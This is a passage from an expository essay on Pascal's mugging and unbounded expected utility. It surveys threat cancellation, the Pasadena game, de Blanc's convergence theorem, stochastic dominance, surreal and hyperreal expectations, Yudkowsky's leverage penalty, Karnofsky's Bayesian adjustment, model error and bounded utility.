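Threats can follow the same pattern. Suppose each threat is twice as large as the last and half as probable, so that each contributes 1 to the total, and each has an exact counter-threat that contributes −1. Pairing each threat with its counter-threat gives (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ..., which is 0. Moving the brackets gives 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + ..., which is 1. Adding two threats for every counter-threat makes the total grow without limit, even though every counter-threat is eventually included.

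Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, describes a similar case called the Agnesi game, in which every gain is exactly as likely as a loss of the same size. The gains alone have an infinite expected value and the losses alone a negatively infinite one, so the game's expected value is undefined, as in Martin's table, even though every outcome is finite and the symmetry might suggest a value of zero.

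A defender of cancellation could insist on matching each threat with its own mirror image before adding anything, as the Stranger does in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue. This is sensible if every match is exact. But if each pair leaves a remainder of even 0.1 per cent, their sum, 0.001 + 0.001 + ..., also grows without limit. If some remainders count in favour of refusing, the running total may fluctuate without converging.

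### The Pasadena game

In *Vexing expectations* (2004), the philosophers Nover and Hájek describe the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n if n is odd and loses 2^n/n if n is even. The game's expected value seems to converge, but to a number that depends on the order in which the terms are added.

| Toss of first heads | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
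|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

In this order, the running totals approach the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2, about 0.693). But the sum is only conditionally convergent, because its positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ..., sum to infinity, and its negative terms alone sum to negative infinity.

This makes it possible to reach any total. To reach 2, we add positive terms until the total passes 2, which takes eight of them. We then subtract 1/2, add more positive terms until the total passes 2 again, subtract 1/4, and continue in the same way. This uses each term exactly once, and because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 2. The same method works for a million or minus a million. Nover and Hájek point out that rearranging the table of payoffs can make the game look as good or as bad as we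 like, though the game itself hasn't changed.

Now let the positive terms be threats and the negative terms counter-threats. Their probabilities can be as tiny as one likes, provided the harms are correspondingly large. Suppose complying costs 0.5. Here is what the rule recommends for the same list of threats in different orders:

| Repeating pattern | Expected harm avoided by complying | Verdict |
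|---|---|---|
| Four threats, one counter-threat | 1.39 | Comply |
| One threat, one counter-threat | 0.69 | Comply |
| One threat, two counter-threats | 0.35 | Refuse |
| One threat, four counter-threats | 0 | Refuse |
| One threat, eight counter-threats | −0.35 | Refuse |

Adding two counter-threats after each threat, for example, gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + .... Combining each threat with the counter-threat just after it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., which is half of the original sum. Adding four counter-threats after each threat gives exactly zero, so whether the threats cancel depends on the order in which they are added.

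Perhaps ln 2 is the right value for the game itself, since coin tosses come one after another. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has also defended a "weak" expectation for the game, based on a player's probable average winnings over many plays. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified version of the game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of a single play's value.

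A list of imaginary threats has no natural order. One could add them up by size of harm, probability or program length, or in the order people thought of them. Someone who wants the total to favour paying, or refusing, can look for an order that gives that answer.

### De Blanc's theorem

These examples use terms chosen to cause trouble. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a broad class of reasoners will run into trouble anyway. He models the world as an unknown function. The agent puts in a whole number, which stands for an action, and gets back another, which stands for the result. It has tried a few inputs and is considering a new one. The theorem makes three assumptions:

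- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen.
- A computer could calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities from the function's program. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded function that a computer could calculate.

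The expected utility of the new input therefore does not converge. The Solomonoff prior satisfies the assumption about lower limits, because a hypothesis with a program n bits long has a probability of at least about 2^(−n), even if nobody knows whether a shorter program exists.

The proof relies on the enormous numbers that short programs can produce. When the first n programs in a numbered list are run on the new input, B(n) is the largest output from those that finish. De Blanc shows that B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. He then converts each record-setting program into a hypothesis about the world that fits all the agent's observations. Under that hypothesis, the new input will produce a result whose utility, positive or negative, is at least as large in magnitude as the program's output.

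A computer could carry out this conversion, so the lower limits on the probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, while the utilities grow as fast as B. In infinitely many terms, the utility is therefore at least one divided by the probability, so the product of the two is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms that large can't converge to a finite total.

This formalizes Yudkowsky's worry, from the same year, that the size of a threat can grow far faster than its probability shrinks. It is also worse than the Pasadena game because no ordering of the terms gives a finite total, whereas some orderings do in the Pasadena game.

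De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about everything it will ever perceive. If its utility is unbounded in both directions, in a way that a computer could detect, every policy has an undefined expected utility, so the agent has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility". De Blanc suggests considering fewer hypotheses, using a utility function that no computer can calculate, or having the agent care about something other than its own perceptions. The theorem no longer applies after this last change, but expected utilities might still fail to converge. He thinks the simplest remedy may be bounded utility, which guarantees convergence.

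### Does the failure count against the mugger?

An undefined sum gives the victim no reason, in terms of expected utility, either to pay the mugger or to refuse. If the threats added up to zero, she could decide on ordinary grounds and keep her five dollars. But an undefined sum is still undefined after subtracting five dollars, so neither paying nor refusing has an expected utility.

The problem arises even without a mugger. De Blanc's theorem applies to any action the agent hasn't tried, and a person buying a sandwich can imagine as many threats as a person being mugged. Wilkinson gives the example of someone choosing between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast, with no evidence that either would affect the future differently. If the value of the future has no expectation, the rule doesn't even imply that the two cereals are equally good, or that saving a child's life is better than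 doing nothing.

Any chance that someone will one day play a Pasadena game for moral stakes would be enough to make the expected value undefined. Wilkinson admits that one might reasonably give such a game a probability of zero, so he offers a less contrived example. He imagines civilisation spreading through space in clusters that drift too far apart for a single disaster to reach them all. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and life in them may be good or bad on average. In this model, enormous totals of happiness or misery remain likely enough to leave the expected value undefined. Anyone who gives the model even a slight chance of being right faces the same problem.

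If the mugger's threat counts for nothing because the sum is undefined, then so does every ordinary reason for acting. Wilkinson considers this conclusion absurd and argues that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can avoid it.

One natural extension, Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, compares two options in each possible state of the world and adds up only the differences. If saving a child makes every possible future better by the same amount, the average difference is that amount, even though neither option has an expected value of its own. The theory is little help with a mugger, because paying and refusing differ in their outcomes under the threats and counter-threats, so these all stay in the sum. Wilkinson also argues that several existing extensions, including Colyvan's, fail for choices people really face.

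### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a rule that doesn't require an infinite sum. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays two dollars if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because it is just as likely to pay at least one dollar and more likely to pay two. Tarsney suggests that a person may choose any option that no other option dominates.

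Under this rule, a person may choose either a St. Petersburg ticket or a sure payoff of 100. But she may not choose the ticket if she could instead have one with every prize increased by 1. The same is true for the Pasadena game.

On its own, the rule is too permissive, because it allows someone to choose a 51 per cent chance of saving ten lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving a thousand. Tarsney's main result is that the rule becomes much stricter for people who are very uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains.

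Imagine a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and of losing one. For any target for the total value of the universe, the gamble can help to reach it if the rest of the universe falls short by up to two lives. It can cause a miss if the rest of the universe meets the target with less than one life to spare. The helpful range is twice as wide, so if a person's uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe is spread thinly and evenly enough, the gamble improves her chances of reaching every target. It then dominates doing nothing, and she has to take it.

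This makes the rule nearly as demanding as expected value in ordinary cases, but not in cases that depend on very unlikely outcomes. Tarsney considers a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of causing one death, for someone who is 95 per cent sure that the value of everything else lies within a range of 1,000 lives.

| Lives the gamble might save | Chance of saving them above which expected value favours it | Chance above which it dominates doing nothing |
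|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

For the larger prize, the probability must be twelve times as high as it would need to be under expected value reasoning. Below some probability, no prize is large enough to make the gamble mandatory. When the alternative is saving one life for certain, this threshold is roughly 1 divided by the spread of the person's uncertainty, measured in lives. Tarsney thinks a spread of a billion is a conservative estimate, which makes the threshold about one in a billion. Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, which is ten million times lower, so the rule permits Pascal either to keep his wallet or to hand it over.

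However, the threshold could be much lower. It falls as the spread grows, and also as the price shrinks, because the unlikely payoff then has a smaller loss to offset. If losing the wallet is a thousandth as bad as losing a life and the spread is 10^15 lives, the threshold is about one in 10^18. Pascal would then have to pay if the offer were large enough.

The threshold also applies to all the relevant outcomes together, so a long list of threats supporting the same demand might pass it even if no single threat did. Tarsney's main theorems assume that each option has only finitely many possible payoffs apart from the background, so they don't settle what to do about an infinite list.

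Tarsney uses a story to explain how uncertainty about distant galaxies could affect a decision about a wallet. Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose that a box will later add or subtract a random number of years, often thousands. The 100 years are no longer guaranteed. For any number of years, including 100, the gamble now gives him a better chance of living at least that long, so it is hard to see what reason he could still have for refusing it.

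### Surreal utilities

Other repairs keep expected utility but use a larger number system. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) uses the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway discovered. They include the ordinary numbers, an infinite number called ω, and others such as ω − 1, ω/2 and 1/ω. They follow the usual rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0 rather than undefined.

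Chen and Rubio apply these numbers to three rival gods. Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. Salvation is worth ω, damnation −ω, and an ordinary life 100. If the probabilities are 50 per cent for Zeus, 30 for Athena, 10 for Apollo and 10 for no god, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism is worth −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are instead 10, 20, 20 and 50 per cent, atheism is better, at 0.3ω + 50 compared with 0.1ω + 50 for following Zeus. As with Jackson and Rogers's method, which option is better depends on the person's probabilities.

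Surreal arithmetic doesn't help against a mugger who makes a finite threat. It gives the same results as ordinary arithmetic for finite numbers, so the victim should still pay whenever (p − q)V > c. A mugger who threatens an infinite harm has an even stronger case. If p exceeds q by any non-infinitesimal amount, that difference multiplied by ω outweighs every finite cost. He can also name a higher order of infinity. In another of Chen and Rubio's examples, Apollo's reward is so much greater than Zeus's that atheism is the best choice, even though Zeus is five times as likely to exist. Only an infinitesimal probability would prevent the larger infinity from dominating. The theory also covers only finitely many possible states, so it cannot be used to add up an endless list of threats.

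### Ord's infinite expected values

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) does add up endless lists. It uses the hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal members, and gives each sum a value based on its whole sequence of running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the infinite number defined by this sequence ω. For 2 + 2 + 2 + ..., the totals are twice as large, so the value is 2ω. Under this method, a 50 per cent chance of a St. Petersburg ticket is worth half as much as a ticket, whereas the standard theory gives both the same infinite value.

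The order of the terms still matters. Adding up the expected value of the St. Petersburg game toss by toss gives ω. Ord instead adds the terms in order of payoff size, one whole number at a time, and gets a much smaller infinity, about log₂ ω. His method assigns the Agnesi game a value of zero, so it supports cancellation when threats and counter-threats match perfectly.

Ord's method is less decisive when the running totals keep changing sign. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., they are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ... The sum is either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in how the hyperreals are constructed, so Ord concludes that there is no fact about whether it is positive. If these were the expected harms of threats and counter-threats, he couldn't say whether to pay. But adding 7 to any term raises the total by exactly 7 under any construction. Ord can therefore still recommend saving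 a child when the background threats are the same whether or not the child is saved.

Some of this indeterminacy may be unavoidable. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) cites a 2016 result by Lauwers that, under fairly weak assumptions, any ranking of lotteries without finite expected values either leaves some pairs unranked or has no finite description.

Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, adds symmetry principles that give precise answers in some hard cases. If doubling every payoff doubles the value of a game, and swapping gains with losses reverses its sign, the Pasadena game is worth ln 2. Another game pays −2 with probability 1/2, +4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on, so its expected value would be the series −1 + 1 − 1 + ⋯. If the game has value v, the player loses 2 half the time and otherwise faces the same game with every payoff multiplied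 by −2, which is worth −2v. So v = −1 − v, and the game is worth −1/2 rather than zero, even though the terms of the series alternate between −1 and 1.

The LessWrong post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows that a better number system can't remove every difficulty. Suppose a lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, and prizes of 1, 3, 9 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Suppose we then replace each outcome with an even chance of the next prize up or nothing. Every replacement is an improvement, because each prize is more than twice the one before. But the new lottery has the same probabilities as the old one, so it would have to be better than itself. Anyone who wants to keep unbounded utilities has to deny that infinitely many improvements always make a lottery better, or give up some other basic principle.

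Ord accepts a similar drawback. He gives the St. Petersburg ticket an infinite value although it can only pay a finite amount, so a person who gave up something of that value for a ticket would always regret it. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that people with preferences like these can't value the ticket the same as any possible outcome.

Ord's method does not protect anyone from a single finite threat, because it barely changes ordinary finite expected values. He acknowledges that his theory is fanatical about infinite prizes, because any ordinary chance of one, however small, beats every finite good. His best guess is that the answer lies in limits on how much morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose an option that isn't the best. If so, paying the mugger might be better, but his victim would do nothing wrong by keeping her five dollars.

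## Can Bayesian reasoning make the probability small enough?

Better ways of adding up infinite sums do little about a mugger who makes a single finite threat. Pascal first replies to Bostrom's mugger that bigger promises are less believable. That would be enough if the probability fell at least as fast as the stakes grew, because p × V would then stay below some limit. Under the Solomonoff prior, the probability falls more slowly than this, so a defender of Pascal's reply needs another reason to think that large claims are so improbable.

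### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested doubting the victim's importance, because few people can ever be in a position to save or doom N people. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) develops this suggestion and calls the resulting rule a leverage penalty.

The rule comes from counting. In a world of M people where only one person controls each person's fate, at most M/N people can each control N fates, because no two of them can control the same one. The probability that a person picked at random is one of them is therefore at most (M/N) ÷ M, which is 1/N. Yudkowsky allows for shared responsibility. If up to ten people can share control over an outcome, and up to ten such outcomes can settle a person's fate, the limit becomes 100/N. The extra factor of 100 hardly matters when N is enormous.

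With a prior of 1/N, a threat to kill N people has an expected harm of (1/N) × N, or one death, whether N is a thousand or 3^^^^3. The same limit applies to a counter-threat, since N lives also depend on her choice if a being would kill N people because she paid. Both p and q are then at most about 1/N, so they no longer have to match exactly. If the mugger's words make his threat 0.1 per cent more probable than its opposite, the expected harms differ by about a thousandth of a death.

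Levin's penalty on running time also falls as 1/N, but it makes large universes improbable. Under Hanson's rule, 3^^^^3 people may well exist, but their lives are unlikely to depend on one person's five dollars.

The rule isn't enough by itself, because saving one expected life for five dollars is still a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the victim haggles until the mugger offers to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. Under the rule, this smaller claim is 500 times more likely to be true, so she still expects to save one life, and she pays. There are also infinitely many possible muggers, and if each adds one expected life, the total is infinite.

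Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the Solomonoff prior's penalty for complexity. A threat to N lives that takes K bits to describe then has a prior of about 2^(−K) × 1/N, so it adds about 2^(−K) lives to the sum. These amounts total at most 1 across all possible threats, so the sum converges. A threat that takes 100 bits to describe adds about 10^(−30) lives before any evidence is considered.

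For smaller threats, complexity may be enough to make the probability small enough. A story that takes more than 332 bits to describe has a prior below 10^(−100), which would cancel out a promise to save 10^100 lives. Yudkowsky thinks no leverage penalty was ever needed to dismiss Bostrom's mugger, who offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Complexity is not enough for numbers like a googolplex, which is 10^(10^100), because nobody can claim that the mugger's story takes 10^100 bits to describe. An AI limited to the matter within reach of Earth could not make a threat that large, but its story may also be much simpler than the mugger's because it doesn't involve an outer universe.

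The rule as stated also counts only people, so it doesn't cover the offer from Bostrom's mugger, who promises all those happy days to Pascal alone. Yudkowsky notes that the same counting works for the points in any finite network of causes and effects. That version might cover Pascal's future days, but it is further from the intuitive idea that few people can be so important.

### Evidence that comes too late

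The main objection to the leverage penalty is that it can prevent a person from learning. Suppose the mugger claims to control 10^100 lives, so the penalty gives his claim a prior of 10^(−100). He then tears open the sky and shows his victim a blazing image of himself at a keyboard. If this sight is 10^20 times as likely when his claim is true as when it is false, Bayes' theorem raises the probability to about 10^(−80). She should still be almost completely certain that he can't save those people.

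If he says a googolplex lives are at stake, she would need evidence that favours him by a googolplex to one. Yudkowsky's very generous upper limit on the evidence a human brain could take in over a century is 10^(10^26) to one, which is far too little. It would always be more likely that her neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the experience than that he was telling the truth. Yudkowsky calls a person in this position Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

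The Muggle in his story works at a physics institute. A colleague finds a few simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The Muggle calculates that if they are right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Those people's existence would then depend on what humans do now. The penalty gives this almost no probability, so he rejects the equations. This is a serious problem for the penalty, because the number of people who might benefit from a physical theory seems to have nothing to do with whether it is true.

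The penalty is easier to overcome on the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that their future depends on the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10^(−68). Overcoming it takes 226 bits of evidence, and a person gets far more than that by looking around the room, provided that such experiences are rare in the universe. People often overcome very low priors. For example, anyone who tosses a coin a hundred times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence that had one chance in 2^100 of occurring.

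The Muggle is also wrong to refuse to pay. If the evidence favours the mugger by L to one, the probability rises from 1/N to L/N, and the expected number of lives saved is L. If a gap in the sky favours him by a billion to one, paying saves an expected billion lives, however many he claims he can save. Yudkowsky prefers this response to the Muggle's, but finds it suspicious that the victim pays while remaining almost certain that her money does nothing. Her decision to pay also depends on ignoring the complexity of the mugger's story. If the story takes 100 bits to describe, the expected benefit falls from a billion lives to about 10^(−21) of a life, so she should wait for better evidence.

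Yudkowsky says he would question the prior instead. His example is a claim with a prior of 10^(−100) and evidence that favours it by 10^10 to one. The usual calculation raises the probability to 10^(−90). But evidence that strong for a false claim should turn up about once in ten billion tries, so he would conclude that the prior was probably wrong, hand over the five dollars and listen.

The mugger answers that if seeing something with billion-to-one odds against it would persuade Yudkowsky to take the claim seriously, he must already give the claim a probability not far below one in a billion. Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent. He replies that no finite mind can work out everything its beliefs imply, and that the mugger has to produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. This is a sensible way for a person to behave, but it is hard to program into a machine. Yudkowsky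 describes the problem as still wide open.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Experience gives another reason to discount large claims. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell to evaluate charities. In his 2011 GiveWell blog post *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, he objected to donors who multiplied a few rough guesses together and gave to whichever charity had the highest result.

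He illustrates the problem with a website that ranks beers. BeerAdvocate treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70 and ranks higher, because three reviews are weak evidence that a beer is exceptional.

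Karnofsky treats a claim about the value of an action in the same way, as a noisy measurement. Suppose that the values of actions in general follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. Someone estimates that a particular action has value X, and the error in the estimate has standard deviation t. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. The adjusted value is

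(m/s² + X/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²).

This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with less weight on whichever is less certain. If m is 0, s is 1 and X is 10, a fairly precise estimate with t = 1 gives an adjusted value of 5. A rough one with t = 10 gives about 0.1.

For a mugger, Karnofsky assumes that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so the error t is as large as X itself. With m = 0 and s = 1, the formula becomes

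(1/X) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(1 + X²).

Here is how this compares with the reasoning of someone who is 99.99 per cent sure that the mugger is lying and multiplies X by the remaining 0.0001:

| Claimed value, X | 0.0001 × X | X/(1 + X²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The adjusted value peaks at X = 1 and then falls roughly as 1/X. A threat to harm one person should therefore worry the victim more than a threat to harm a hundred, and a threat to harm 3^^^3 people should hardly worry her. The 99.99 per cent discount is fixed, so a large enough claim always overcomes it.

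### Thin tails and fat tails

The result depends on the shape of the bell curve. At ten standard deviations from the mean, the curve is only about 2 × 10^(−22) times as high as at the centre, and it drops ever faster after that. Enormous values are therefore almost impossible under the prior, before the mugger speaks. His estimate can't change this, because an estimate of X with an error of X is only about 1.65 times as likely if the true value is X as if it is 0.

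Toby Ord, who later wrote *Evaluating the Infinite*, replied under the post that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior. If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next. But he argued that the right distribution for the mugger is neither normal nor log-normal. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which gives very large values more probability.)

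Karnofsky wrote that his analysis extends to log-normal distributions if one applies it to the logarithms. Steven Kaas (2013) points out in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* that this changes the answer, because averaging logarithms gives too little weight to large values. Suppose the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, and the typical action is worth 1. A claimed value of a million then becomes about 1,284 after adjustment, and the adjusted value grows with the square root of the claim. If the error instead grows as large as the logarithm of the claim, the adjusted value levels off at about 1.65, the average under the prior, rather than falling towards zero as it does in Karnofsky's analysis.

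Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. That puts the boundary at 1/X, as in Hanson's rule. Hanson's counting argument gives a reason to expect the probability to fall that fast, while Karnofsky relied on a general sense of how much good actions usually do. Kaas doubts that such experience applies to cases very different from those it came from. A person who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere can't conclude that the first swan she sees in the southern hemisphere has only one chance in a million of being another colour.

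Kaas was mainly defending charities that try to prevent human extinction, including Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which paid for his essay. He argues that the normal prior would have ruled out things that have already happened. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who says that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Yet under a normal distribution, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations better than the median is one in hundreds of billions.

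Asteroids provide another example. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. A search costing roughly 100 million dollars ruled out an imminent impact of that size. Kaas calculates that this saved one living person for every 10,000 dollars on average, and also protected everyone who might live later. Shulman uses the example to argue against thin-tailed priors. Tracking asteroids was immensely valuable if humanity may have a long and populous future. Someone whose prior rules out immensely valuable charities must therefore conclude that humanity has no such future, and it is absurd to infer that from a belief about charities.

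Kaas then tries a prior with a fatter tail that still falls faster than 1/X. This prior gives one chance in 1,000 that a charity saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, as people claim good international aid does, and one in a million that it saves at least 100,000. Ordinary evidence can overcome odds like these. A traveller who meets a friend in a foreign city soon becomes sure who it is, though the odds against meeting that person may have been billions to one.

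If the tail falls more slowly than 1/X, as it does under the Solomonoff prior, the mugging works again. Kaas's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who uses the adjustment to dismiss all efforts to prevent extinction, but it doesn't show that a particular charity is any good. In the discussion below his essay, he acknowledged that Karnofsky had never claimed to rule out such charities in general and had objected only to the argument that even a tiny chance of success is enough.

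### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small probability can be as unreliable as a very large estimate of value. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let D be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

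P(D) = P(D if A) × P(A) + P(D if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is. Nearly all the risk then comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, which contributes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and makes the overall probability about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

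A 1-in-1,000 chance of error may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Studies of hospitals suggest that about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though lives depend on the right dose. Models can also be wrong, as in 1954, when the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

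Their main examples come from particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States would create "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into strangelets. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10^(−9) per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3 per cent. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on Earth having survived natural collisions, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived. Their corrected figure was even lower, at less than 10^(−12) per year, though it depended on further assumptions.

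*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme number from a talk at Oxford, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Such a figure may be correct if the physics behind it is, but nobody can be that sure of the physics.

Combining independent arguments can lower the probability. Mangano and Steven Giddings argue in a safety analysis that black holes should evaporate almost at once, that stable ones would probably lack the electrical properties needed to be dangerous, and that any that could quickly consume Earth would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have one chance in 1,000 of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. Getting below 10^(−40) this way would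 take fourteen such arguments.

A rough estimate can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. But it is a mistake to assume that a figure like 10^(−40) already includes the chance of being wrong.

### Dismissing a threat with a minute number

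People who dismiss speculative AI threats face the same difficulty. Suppose a woman gives such a threat a probability of 10^(−30), the harm is 10^15 units, and she would lose 5 units by complying. Her expected loss from refusing seems to be only 10^(−15) units. But if there is a one in 1,000 chance that her reasoning is flawed, and a one in a million chance that the threat is real if her reasoning is flawed, the probability is about one in a billion. The expected loss is then a million units, so on this calculation she should comply.

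Critics of Ord and colleagues objected that such reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that when an action has no plausible way of causing the disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause it, so the expected losses balance. This reply relies on a counter-threat, and the woman can use one too. A flaw in her reasoning may raise both the probability that the AI punishes those who refuse and the probability that it punishes those who comply. She no longer needs to defend the figure of 10^(−30), but she does need a reason to think that her mistakes wouldn't favour one side, because with stakes this large a slight bias would matter.

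Yudkowsky gives another reason why human fallibility can't give every wild claim a non-negligible probability. The probabilities of mutually incompatible claims can't add up to more than 1, so at most a billion of them can each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Most invented threats must therefore be extremely improbable even if our present reasoning is flawed. Ord and colleagues also acknowledge that people can justify small probabilities when they understand the process, as they do with lotteries. A collider disaster is different because it involves a specific mechanism in physics that nobody fully understands. A flaw in the safety case would make that disaster noticeably more likely, whereas a flaw in someone's case against goblins would barely raise the probability that any particular goblin exists.

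Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper. Even with a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is right would raise the average to about one in ten million. Karnofsky objected to this passage because it keeps a fixed share of the larger figure, just as the 99.99 per cent discount does for the mugger. Ord answered that the calculation is perfectly Bayesian but doesn't assume a normal prior, so the two disagree about which prior to use.

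Kaas points out that doubt about the prior is also a problem for the leverage penalty. Suppose a woman is almost certain that Hanson is right, but gives one chance in a million to the view that the Solomonoff prior needs no leverage penalty. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, the probability of his threat is at least 10^(−6) × 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−307). With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even that is enough to make her pay. Yudkowsky's point about incompatible claims doesn't help her, because the probabilities in the Solomonoff prior already add up to no more than 1. The leverage penalty protects her only if her doubt about it is not much larger than one part in 3^^^^3.

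## Should we cap utilities or ignore tiny probabilities?

Anyone who dismisses Pascal's mugger by giving his threat a tiny probability has to be almost perfectly sure of that probability. Two other responses keep the probability estimates and change the decision rule. Bounded utility limits how much any outcome can matter, and probability discounting treats every probability below some threshold as zero. Both can work even if no opposing threat offsets the mugger's.

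### A ceiling and a floor

Suppose nothing that happens can cost a woman more than B units of utility. She should comply only if (p − q)V > c. V can't be larger than B, and p − q can't be larger than p, so she can refuse whenever

p < c/B.

Once the harm reaches the cap B, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. The cap also keeps the total finite for an endless list of threats.

How much a cap protects her depends on how high it is. We can compare five dollars with lives by looking at what the money would do elsewhere. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites GiveWell's estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents one young child's death for every 3,710 dollars in donations. If she hands five dollars to a mugger instead, she gives up about 1/740 of a life.

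| Most that can be lost | She refuses when the probability is below |
|---|---|
| 1 million lives | one in 740 million |
| 10 billion lives | one in 7.4 trillion |
| 10^80 lives | one in 7.4 × 10^82 |

Even with the highest of these caps, she can refuse Yudkowsky's mugger without relying on the leverage penalty. If his story takes 1,000 bits to describe, the Solomonoff prior gives it a probability of about 10^(−301), which is too low for the capped payoff to justify paying him.

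The cap is less helpful when the probability is merely small. The chance that her reasoning is flawed might raise the probability of a speculative AI threat to one in a billion. With a cap of 10 billion lives, the expected loss is then up to ten lives, so she should pay the five dollars unless a counter-threat offsets it. To justify refusing, she would need a cap of about 1.3 million lives. She would then have to count a war that killed 50 million people as hardly any worse than one that killed 2 million, and saving five dollars is a poor reason to accept such a terrible conclusion.

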